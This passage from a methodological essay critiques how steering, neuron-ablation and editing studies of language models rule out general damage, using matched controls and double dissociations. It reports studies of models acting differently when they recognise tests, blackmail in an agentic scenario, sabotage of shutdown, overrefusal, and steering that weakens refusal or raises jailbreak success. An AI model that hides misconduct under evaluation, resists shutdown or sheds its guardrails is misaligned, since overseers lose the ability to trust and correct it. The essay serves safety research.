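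The comparison with random controls is evidence that not just any push would have caused the increase. But if those controls were ordinary random directions, they were the most lenient kind of control in SteerCheck. The standout result also comes from one of several vectors that Anthropic tried, so the amount of searching matters.

Researchers also cannot easily tell whether steering removed the model's recognition of a test or only its remarks about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the two diverge. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A fall in such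 mentions is therefore poor evidence that a model no longer recognises tests.

Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to estimate Claude's unspoken awareness of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues tested activation oracles and other methods on a version of Qwen3.5-27B. They had trained this model to add a marker to its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. None of the methods reliably predicted the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. The methods may work better on Claude, because training had changed the Qwen model in unusual ways, but the result leaves doubt about any claim that steering has removed unspoken awareness.

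*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, by Hua and others, avoids part of this difficulty by training evaluation awareness into a model. The model learned to add type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering then made it write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt indicated a test. Because the researchers had trained the model's deployment behaviour, they could check whether steering produced it. No such standard exists for Claude, because nobody has an independent measure of how often it would misbehave if it believed a scenario was real.

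### A vector about bookshelves

In 2026, AISI's Model Transparency Team followed Anthropic's procedure in the GLM-5 replication mentioned in the first section. According to Smith's machine-written summary, the team used the same Agentic Misalignment blackmail scenario as Anthropic. They built each vector from contrasting sentences and added it at all layers at once.

The shelf vector, one of the unrelated controls, came from sentences that differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the bottom or top shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector intended to suppress evaluation awareness, but Smith gives no rates, so it is unclear how close the match was. Smith also attributes the evaluation-awareness vector to Anthropic, though its label, "hua_et_al", suggests that it came from the work on type hints, which Donnelly and colleagues treat as separate from Anthropic's.

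When steered towards the bottom shelf, the model typically resorted to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, it didn't blackmail and often remarked that the scenario was an evaluation. The effects didn't always grow with steering strength, and sometimes changed direction. The team monitored the model's scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software tools correctly, to check that steering hadn't catastrophically degraded the model.

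General degradation is a poor explanation for these results. A check for catastrophic loss could miss moderate damage, but moderate damage should make blackmail rarer in both directions, whereas one direction produced it and the other prevented it. The intended meaning of the sentences is also a poor explanation, because they were about shelves. The results fit a non-specific effect in a model that still works. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al.) similarly showed that random directions alone can weaken refusal.

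Two things could explain why a sentence about a shelf affected blackmail. The difference between two sentences lies in the part of activation space that the model uses for text, so it may overlap with other meaningful directions more than a random vector does. This fits SteerCheck's results, in which the 95th percentile for subspace controls reached 91% of the real vector's effect, compared with 56% for random directions. A vector made from one pair of sentences also keeps every accidental difference between them, since there are no other pairs to average them out.

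The model's behavior in the scenario may also be easy to change. Raising the log-odds of blackmail by 1 increases the rate from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. Almost any vector could therefore have a large effect when the starting rate is near 50%. This is a good reason to test controls on the same prompts as the real vector, and to be careful about comparing effects between models with different starting rates.

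The AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably revealing real evaluation gaming. But they want more work done before anyone relies on the results, including studies of how unrelated vectors affect models, and they advise caution about safety claims based on steering. Their early results suggest another approach: using vectors to change what the model believes a test is for, such as measuring safety or capability. These vectors seemed at least as effective as those meant to suppress awareness of being tested.

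The team's view is consistent with their data. The shelf vector changed the rates of blackmail and of remarks about evaluation in opposite directions, so it may have affected blackmail by changing whether the model recognised the test. In that case, evaluation awareness does restrain GLM-5, even though a vector unrelated to testing can alter that awareness. Some other results fit this account less well. For example, one vector reduced remarks about evaluation and also made misconduct rarer in the runs without such remarks, whereas less awareness should have made it more common.

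It seems better to compare the intended vector with many unrelated vectors that disrupt the model equally, and see whether its effect stands out from the full range of theirs. Smith suggests that developers should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they are not neutral, but that seems to be a reason to measure their effects on the behaviour.

### When evaluation awareness and refusal share neurons

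Even an intervention that has a clearly larger effect than its controls can change safety behaviour in a way its developers didn't intend. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, point out that a vector meant to reduce evaluation awareness might reduce refusal in two ways. It might stop the model from recognising the test, so that the model no longer behaves well for the evaluator, or it might overlap with the model's representation of refusal and weaken it directly. The second would be guardrail erosion, which the developer could mistake for evidence that the model had been faking good behaviour.

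Feng and colleagues looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences where a reasoning model mentioned being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average value for the other sentences. In the main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned being tested before the intervention, and at most 1.4% did afterward. Accuracy on general benchmarks did not change. As a control, they fixed the same number of random neurons in the same layers at their own averages, which had little effect on how often the model mentioned being tested.

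The control separated specific from non-specific effects less clearly on a second measure, a probe that Feng and colleagues built to read evaluation awareness directly from the activations. When they fixed 30,000 neurons and applied the probe to prompts before the model began to reason, the score fell by 1.98 for the chosen neurons and by 1.07 for random ones. More than half of the fall for the chosen neurons could therefore be non-specific. The control matches the number of neurons and their layers but not how much fixing them changes the model's activations, which may also differ between chosen and random neurons.

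In QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, holding the chosen neurons fixed also reduced refusal, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that the loss of remarks about a test accounts for only 4–10% of the drop in refusal. Donnelly and colleagues cite a compatible result from Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

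To measure the direct route, Feng and colleagues fixed the same neurons again but left their combined output along a known refusal direction unchanged. The model still almost never mentioned a test, but about half of the lost refusal returned. About half of the effect on refusal therefore came from removing part of the refusal signal itself, which a comparison with random neurons could not have shown. The rest may come from losing unspoken evaluation awareness or other functions of those 5,000 neurons.

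## Tests on unrelated behaviours

When Feng and colleagues held fixed the neurons linked to remarks about being tested, refusal fell as well, which they found only because they measured it. Any study of an intervention needs to measure behaviours that the intervention should not affect. If those behaviours stay the same, general degradation is a less likely explanation for the change in the target behaviour. If they also change, the pattern of changes can help to distinguish broad damage from a link between particular behaviours.

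### Choosing the comparison behaviours

Suppose a researcher claims to have suppressed deception in a model and checks that it can still name capital cities. This check is too easy, because a mild loss of ability can prevent multi-step deception while leaving simple recall intact.

Researchers who study brain injury have long known about this problem. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) describe how performance changes as a person loses an underlying capacity such as attention or working memory. On some tasks it falls in proportion to the loss, but on well-practised tasks it stays near its ceiling until much of the capacity has gone, and then drops sharply. Language models may not follow the same curves, but Raj's steered models fit the general pattern. They lost about 10 points on multi-step arithmetic at settings chosen to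 lower multiple-choice scores by no more than 3 points.

A comparison task can also be too hard. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on the target task, which was copying, and 0.0% on the comparison task, which was arithmetic. No ablation could lower the arithmetic score, so any head that mattered for copying would have looked specific to copying. The probability of the correct answer was a more useful measure, because it can fall even if the model never gives that answer. By this measure, ablating five chosen heads harmed copying far more than ablating random heads did (p = 0.001). But the evidence that the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

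A good comparison behaviour resembles the target behaviour in starting score, reply length and the number of steps the model must get right. If the target is deception, the comparison could be a guessing game in which the model keeps a word secret but answers every question truthfully.

Two equally difficult behaviours can still differ in how easily they change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that the behaviour being measured explained 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the choice of steering vector explained 5–15%. A researcher can estimate this sensitivity by applying several unrelated vectors and recording how far each behaviour moves, and can then choose comparison behaviours that move about as much as the target.

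### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when an intervention lowers one behaviour and spares another. This is weak evidence against general damage, because the affected behaviour may just be more fragile.

A double dissociation adds a second intervention with the opposite effect. Bates and colleagues credit Teuber (1955) with the first clear working definition, and Shallice (1988) with the first detailed discussion of how performance curves can mislead. The table gives an invented example.

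| | Deceives in a role-play (X) | Solves logic puzzles (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 60% |
| Intervention A | 20% | 59% |
| Intervention B | 58% | 25% |

Suppose both behaviours depend on a single general ability, and losing some of it never raises either score. X is lower under A than under B, so A must have left the model with less of this ability than B did. But Y is lower under B than under A, which implies the opposite, so a single general loss can't explain the table. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general proof of this kind.

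The argument works only if the researcher compares the two interventions on each behaviour. Bates and colleagues illustrate what can otherwise go wrong with two patients, one with 75% of normal capacity and one with 30%. Suppose they score 75 and 30 on a task where performance falls in proportion to capacity, and 99 and 10 on a task with an S-shaped curve. The milder patient scores higher on both tasks, so a difference in severity explains all four scores. But comparing each patient's own two scores would suggest a double dissociation, because the milder patient does better on the S-shaped task and the other does better on the proportional one.

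A single kind of damage can also produce a crossed pattern if one of the scores rises and then falls as damage grows. When Cao and colleagues steered more strongly, the rate of coherent, harmful answers rose and then fell. Suppose intervention A does moderate damage and B does severe damage. A could raise the rate of harmful answers and barely affect a benchmark score, while B could ruin the benchmark score and leave the rate of harmful answers near zero. A researcher might conclude that A affects safety and B affects ability, although B is only a stronger version of A.

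The researcher must also know whether damage raises or lowers each score. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* points out that reversing the direction of one measure turns a dissociation into an association. Refusal scores are open to this problem because gibberish can raise or lower them, depending on the scorer. Dunn and Kirsner proposed one solution, which is to look for a "reversed association", in which the two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. One of those comparisons is then a double dissociation, regardless of the direction in which each measure is scored.

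### What a crossed pattern leaves open

A sound double dissociation rules out a single general loss, but two different kinds of general damage could still produce it. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) describes two ways of disturbing a model's activations that are unrelated to any particular behaviour. One rotated the activations and the other changed their length, and both moved them the same distance. Rotation harmed the model's ability to predict text up to 42 times as much as changing the length did. Changing the length did more harm to subject-verb agreement, where accuracy fell by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for rotation. At twice the distance, the gap narrowed, with falls of 33.5% and 12.4%.

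The pattern also doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for each behaviour. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a small network that Plaut (1995) trained to link written words to their meanings. The network had feed-forward connections, which pass signals onwards, and recurrent ones, which pass them back. Concrete words had more features of meaning and made better use of the recurrent connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore hurt performance more on abstract words, and damaging the recurrent ones hurt it more on concrete words, even though the same network processed both.

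Similar doubts apply to safety behaviours. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), two components of a refusal direction in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT had separable effects. Steering with one produced warnings about unsafe content, and steering with the other produced deflections in which the model talked about itself. The paper notes that the model might have two refusal circuits, or two classifiers that feed a shared one. Some further evidence is that one component had an effect from layer 9 onwards and the other only from layer 20.

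Selection can produce crossed patterns too. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who tries hundreds of ablations and reports the two most lopsided ones could easily find such a pattern. Bates and colleagues recommend judging each case against the normal correlation between the two measures. Suppose random ablations cause losses on X and Y that each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the correlation between the losses is 0.9, an ablation for which the loss on X minus the loss on Y is 15 points above average is 3.4 standard deviations from the average difference. If the correlation is 0.2, the same ablation is only 1.2 standard deviations away, which is ordinary.

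A double dissociation may be visible only when the interventions are small, before both cause general loss. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes ablations meant to reproduce two human language disorders, Broca's aphasia (halting speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). In the model OLMo, scores on a clinical language test fell to similar low levels under both ablations as their size increased. Random ablations of the same size did much less harm. In OLMoE, which routes each token through only some of its parts, the two ablations remained easier to tell apart.

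Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers should judge each case alongside other evidence. That seems right for language models too. But a safety researcher often needs to show only that a single general loss of capability didn't cause the result, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model has a separate deception module.

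### Neighbouring facts in knowledge editing

In knowledge editing, whether a test detects side effects can depend on which facts it checks. When Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, they first checked for side effects using randomly chosen, unrelated facts. Accuracy on these facts was 24.2% in the original GPT-2 XL and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with any of seven methods. Meng and colleagues concluded that the check was insensitive, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects.

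They therefore built a neighbourhood test. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the test asks about other things in Seattle and records how often the model still considers Seattle more likely than Paris. The original GPT-2 XL passed 78.1% of these tests and ROME's edited models passed 75.4%. An older method, MEND, passed only 37.9%, although its score on random facts had been almost the same as the original model's. (The two tests used different sets of edits.)

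A year later, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that the neighbourhood test was also too easy. They put the edited fact in front of each test prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the share of tests that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, passed. FT-L is fine-tuning restricted to small changes in one layer, and MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the edit over several layers.

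| Editing method | Original prompts | Edited fact placed in front |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also did worse on the harder prompts, so the edits can't have caused the whole drop. The gap between the edited and unedited models is a better measure. It grew from 4 points to 30 for ROME and from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, but only from 4 to 9 for FT-L, which replaced MEMIT as the method with the smallest gap. However, FT-L's edits carried over less well to reworded questions.

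The neighbourhood score compares only two possible answers, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence over the model's whole vocabulary. That measure can detect a change such as "Vatican" becoming more likely after an edit that mentions Rome. For ROME in GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as large on the harder prompts.

### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

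Ong and colleagues ran a much broader test in August 2026. They built steering vectors for 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. About 50 vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers applied each of these at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, and an LLM judge scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a line to show how each score changed with strength.

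Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33–50% of the pairs tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

In 18–26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, steering towards one behaviour increased a second, but steering towards the second reduced the first. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict such a reversal. Even the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also poorly predicted its effect on refusal, so researchers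 can't use low similarity as evidence that a vector is safe.

General degradation is a poor explanation for these results. Ong and colleagues used only steering strengths at which the text did not become highly repetitive and its perplexity rose by no more than 20%. Their method also mostly ignores damage that is equal in both directions, because if steering either way lowers a score by the same amount, the fitted line is flat and the side effect is measured as zero. This makes the results better evidence of links between behaviours, but the study could therefore understate general damage. A check for curved responses found that they were real but small.

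A broad change in behaviour is not necessarily damage. About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, which ranged from short, minimal answers to answers with more initiative, examples and explanation. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered its initiative score by 0.90 points. A researcher who measured only initiative might conclude that the steering vector had suppressed a tendency to act without being asked, when it had mainly made the model terse.

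Other links were more selective. Roughly half of the significant side effects changed little when Ong and colleagues removed the broad pattern. For four core safety behaviours, the pattern accounted for a little over 40% of the squared effects in the two Gemma models and 60% in Qwen. Safety side effects therefore had more to do with how much the model elaborated in Qwen than in the Gemma models.

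These figures depend heavily on the LLM judge. A second LLM judge agreed closely with it, but when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ratings reached the level of agreement set in advance for only four behaviours.

### General, control and robust specificity

Few studies can measure 67 behaviours, but *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) proposes a smaller set of tests based on three kinds of specificity. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves a closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means it still preserves that behaviour under unusual or adversarial prompts.

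Goyal and Daumé's main example is overrefusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones. They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most methods reduced overrefusal, and only one combination of method and model caused a statistically significant loss of general ability. However, two methods lowered Llama-8B's MMLU accuracy by 7 and 8 points. These drops were not statistically significant, but they suggest that some of the other combinations may also have reduced general ability.

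Refusal of ordinary harmful requests mostly changed little after steering, falling by at most 10 percentage points, partly because the researchers chose each steering strength to raise compliance with harmless requests while keeping it low for harmful ones. Steering made refusal less robust to adversarial prompts in all four models. Since general ability mostly survived, weakened guardrails are a better explanation than general degradation, though the effect could still be non-specific.

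The closely related behaviour is often the target's counterpart. For a vector against sycophancy, it is agreement with a user who is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that such a vector also reduced agreement with factual statements by 20%, and suggests that the vector may overlap with directions involved in refusal. That would make the reduction a specific side effect, but general damage could also cause it if the model had lost the relevant facts. To help decide between these explanations, a researcher could ask the steered model about the same facts without including a user's opinion. If it still answers correctly, it probably hasn't lost the knowledge.

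## Which checks published studies reported and which they left out

Most influential studies of interventions report some of the checks described so far, but few report all of them. A check also provides little evidence if the researchers ran it on a different model, vector or strength from the one they used for their main result.

Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, write that many steering papers either don't measure lost performance or measure it in ways that understate it. They cite Stickland and colleagues (2024), who found that steering made answers to MT-Bench questions worse, in some cases by as much as halving the model's training compute would.

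Two early steering papers measured side effects, but not always where it mattered most. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered selected attention heads to make models answer more truthfully. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which builds a steering vector from one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The table compares these papers with eight studies from earlier sections. In the table, "not found" is weaker than "no", because a study may report a check in an appendix or a companion paper.

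| Study | Ability | Fluency or coherence | Matched control | Other behaviours | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Not found | Repetition score, human ratings | Not found | Unrelated and neighbouring facts | Harder test of neighbouring facts by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, 2023 |
| Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023 | MMLU and two other knowledge tests | Prediction error on web text | Random direction, but much weaker | Not found | Not found |
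| Turner and colleagues, 2023 | Factual completions | Disfluency score | Random vectors, as a test of noise | Perplexity on other topics | MT-Bench under steering, by Stickland and colleagues, 2024 |
| Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024 | MMLU | MT-Bench | Not found | Neighbouring subjects | Retraining by Doshi and Stickland, 2024 |
| Farrell and colleagues, 2024 | Unrelated MMLU questions | Prediction error on web text | Random feature directions | Not found | Not found |
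| Betley and colleagues, 2025 | Some standard benchmarks | Coherence gate | Secure and educational code | Hard to apply | Right and wrong answers to the same questions, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; odd but harmless data, by Gupta and colleagues, 2026 |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025 | Not found | Incoherent answers replaced | Right answers to the same questions | Hard to apply | Ability tests on open-weight models by Domingues and colleagues, 2026 |
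| Cao and colleagues, 2026 | Not found | Coherence gate, with counts | Secure-code vector of a different length | Not found | Not found |
| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026 | MMLU and TriviaQA | Incomprehensible replies excluded | No | False refusals of harmless requests | Random directions, by Korznikov and colleagues, 2025 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | General benchmarks | Not found | Random neurons in the same layers | Refusal | Not found |

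The last check is hard to apply to emergent misalignment, because the claim is that unrelated behaviours change. In the other studies, the most common weakness is a matched control that is missing or differs in strength from the real intervention. These ten studies aren't a random sample, so the table doesn't show how common each omission is in the field.

Later tests can also change the estimated size of an effect. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), by Panickssery and colleagues, improved on single-pair vectors by averaging over hundreds of contrasting pairs. Braun and colleagues report that Panickssery's team found that large steering strengths reduced the quality of open-ended text, as judged by GPT-4 and by people. Pres and colleagues (2024) retested the method on open-ended text and found it less effective than reported for a variety of behaviours. Tan and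 colleagues (2024) found that many behaviours didn't respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that spurious biases contributed substantially to the effect for some concepts.

### Activation Addition and the untested vector

Turner and colleagues claim that their method changes the topic and sentiment of text while preserving performance on other tasks. Their best evidence comes from a vector that makes GPT-2 XL write about weddings. Adding the vector lowered the model's perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and changed it by less than 1% on other sentences. By comparison, putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence raised perplexity on the unrelated ones by 13.2%. The vector also had a negligible effect on the model's results on a test of nearly 30,000 factual sentences.

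The results on sentiment and toxicity, however, came from a love–hate vector in two other models, OPT and Llama 3. In the sentiment experiments, disfluency, measured as perplexity under another model, rose to between 1.5 and 2.7 times its unsteered level. The paper's list of experiments includes no test of general knowledge for this vector, even though fluency suffered. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine effects on reasoning.

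General damage is still a poor explanation for the change in sentiment. The task was to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. A model that ignored every review would still write something positive or negative, so its success rates in the two directions would add up to 100%. For OPT, they added up to 62% without steering and 99.6% with it, so damage of this kind could explain the result only if steering made the model ignore nearly every review. That is unlikely, because the relevance score of its continuations fell only from 0.43 to 0.39 after positive reviews and from 0.42 to 0.36 after negative ones.

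The wedding vector preserved performance on the tests that Turner and colleagues ran, but given the later MT-Bench results, it isn't safe to assume that steering does so in general. Stickland's group studied steering in other settings, so we can't use their results to estimate how much the love–hate vector reduced reasoning ability.

### A random direction that barely changed the model

Li, Patel and colleagues included a random direction, and the comparison looks decisive. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering LLaMA-7B along the difference between its average activations for true and false answers raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while steering along the random direction raised it only to 31.2%.

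Both directions were applied with a coefficient of 20, but the real one changed the model's predictions much more, with a KL divergence from the unsteered model of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for the random direction. If KL divergence grows with the square of the coefficient, as it roughly does when steering is weak, the random direction would have needed a coefficient about 3.7 times as large to match. The comparison therefore doesn't show how an equally disruptive random direction would have affected truthfulness.

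There are two replies to this objection. First, Li, Patel and colleagues searched for the best strength for each direction separately, so pushing harder along random directions may have done no better, depending on how far the search went. Second, more disruption didn't reliably raise the combined score. When they steered individual activation values instead of whole heads, the KL divergence reached 1.95 and truthfulness rose to 55.3%, but the combined score was only 39.2% because more answers were uninformative.

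Their ability tests also count against general damage in LLaMA-7B. Steering raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Accuracy on Natural Questions also rose, from 46.6% to 51.3%, but this is less informative because the test compared the right answer with one plausible falsehood, so guessing would score about 50%.

The larger gains in truthfulness came from instruction-tuned models, which the main ability results don't cover. In Vicuna, one of these models, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%. But its prediction error on web text also rose, from 2.63 to 3.36, roughly doubling perplexity, and the KL divergence was 1.41. Some of Vicuna's improvement could come from damage that the tests on LLaMA-7B would not reveal.

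### Steering and jailbreaks without a random control

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards behaviours such as sycophancy changed the success rate of jailbreak attacks by up to 57 percentage points. It attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. To rule out general damage, it reports that MMLU and TriviaQA scores stayed "virtually unchanged", typically changing by less than 5%.

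The scores themselves are less reassuring. MMLU accuracy fell by up to 8.5 points in Llama-2-7B and rose by up to 12.3 in Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-7B scored 22.0% with and without steering, which is below chance, so the test couldn't detect a loss of knowledge. Each of the four Qwen models had exactly the same TriviaQA score in every steered condition as without steering. Even slight steering usually changes a few answers, so steering may have been inactive during the test. The table of scores also covers only three of the nine behaviours and omits sycophancy.

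The paper also reports better evidence. Nearly all sets of replies contained less than 5% incomprehensible text, and the researchers excluded such text from the success rate. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on attacks. One vector made the Qwen models refuse harmless requests more often, while another made them refuse less often. A general loss of ability would not easily produce these opposite effects.

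*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* did not report a comparison with a random vector of equal length. Korznikov and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that random directions can raise harmful compliance by up to 13 points. Most of the changes the paper reported for harmful requests without a jailbreak were below 15 points, so a non-specific effect could account for many of them. Such an effect is a less likely explanation for the largest changes with a jailbreak, although the two studies used different prompts and steering strengths.

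The paper's geometric evidence only partly makes up for the missing control. For one type of attack, the correlation between a vector's alignment with the refusal direction and its effect was −0.92 or stronger in five of six models. But the researchers measured each effect as the difference between steering forwards and backwards, so any effect common to both directions would cancel out. They also removed the refusal component from the vectors, which reduced the average effect by about 15–25% in the five larger models. The remaining effect could come from other refusal directions or be non-specific, and testing random vectors would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

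### The position paper's criticism

Gupta and colleagues see a wider pattern in misalignment research of failing to measure "non-target mechanisms", meaning that experiments lack controls to separate the intended phenomenon from simpler explanations. Their first example, which involves no damage to a model, is a study by Schlatter and colleagues. It found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown, and discussed this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

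Their second example is lost ability after fine-tuning. They acknowledge that some studies of emergent misalignment, including the one by Betley's group, already have capability baselines, but object that few studies test a broader range of abilities or compare emergent misalignment with known effects such as catastrophic forgetting. They recommend measuring ability and coherence before and after an intervention, and adding at least one harmless dataset that is unlike the model's usual data.

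### Gaps in the steering benchmarks

Research teams could use a shared benchmark instead of choosing their own checks, but Yang and colleagues argue that earlier steering benchmarks cover only part of what matters. AxBench tests 500 steering targets but measures side effects only on fluency and on whether the reply follows the instruction. SteeringSafety measures how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others, across nine predefined areas. FaithSteer-BENCH checks whether steering preserves ability and still works under changed conditions, but it tests each method at only one strength and omits side effects on safety and language quality. CLaS-Bench covers steering in 32 languages, and SteerEval compares different kinds of behaviour and levels of detail.

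Yang and colleagues make this comparison to introduce their own suite, SteerScope, so they had a reason to emphasise the gaps. The suite fills many of them, but none of its 15 metrics directly measures whether an effect depends on a vector's intended content. They include a separate control for that, a difference-of-averages vector built after randomly dividing the training examples into two groups. A study could therefore report all 15 metrics and still lack a matched control.

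### When leaving out a check is reasonable

One defence of leaving out a control is that showing a behaviour is possible takes less evidence than explaining its cause. If a fine-tuned model writes a coherent plan to harm someone, researchers don't need a matched control to show that it can. But they need to read the output or measure its coherence, and report how often the behaviour occurs. Gupta and colleagues accept exploratory work on these terms, provided that researchers don't present it as confirmation. The defence works poorly for claims that a behaviour disappeared, because general damage can also remove a behaviour that takes skill.

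A related argument is that potentially catastrophic risks may justify action before the evidence is complete. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, incident reporting and outside evaluation. This argument supports taking precautions, but it doesn't make an uncertain explanation of the behaviour more likely to be true.

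A developer who only wants less toxic text may not mind if a random vector would have worked just as well, so a matched control matters little for that purpose. Checks of ability and fluency matter more, because the developer's users will experience any loss. Results without a matched control can therefore support the claim that steering is a useful tool in the tested setting. Li, Patel and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they say they make no claims about how their method changes a model's internal representations. But they also suggest that models may internally represent how likely a statement is to be true, and better answers alone can't establish that.

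The third defence for leaving out a check is that it takes too much compute. Controls for fine-tuning can require a new training run for each dataset, and a significance test like Luo and colleagues' needs hundreds of control vectors. To limit compute, Yang and colleagues ran some benchmarks on all 500 concepts and the more compute-intensive ones on 50. Limited compute is a good reason to run a check on fewer settings or leave it to later work, as long as researchers narrow their claims to match and don't make a causal claim that depends on the missing check.

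A basic control for steering often adds little computation. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested nine behaviours at six nonzero strengths, with three kinds of prompt and six models. If the researchers ran every combination, that makes 990 conditions, including the unsteered runs. Testing 20 random vectors, each added and subtracted at the highest strength in one model under one attack, would have added 40 conditions, or about 4%.
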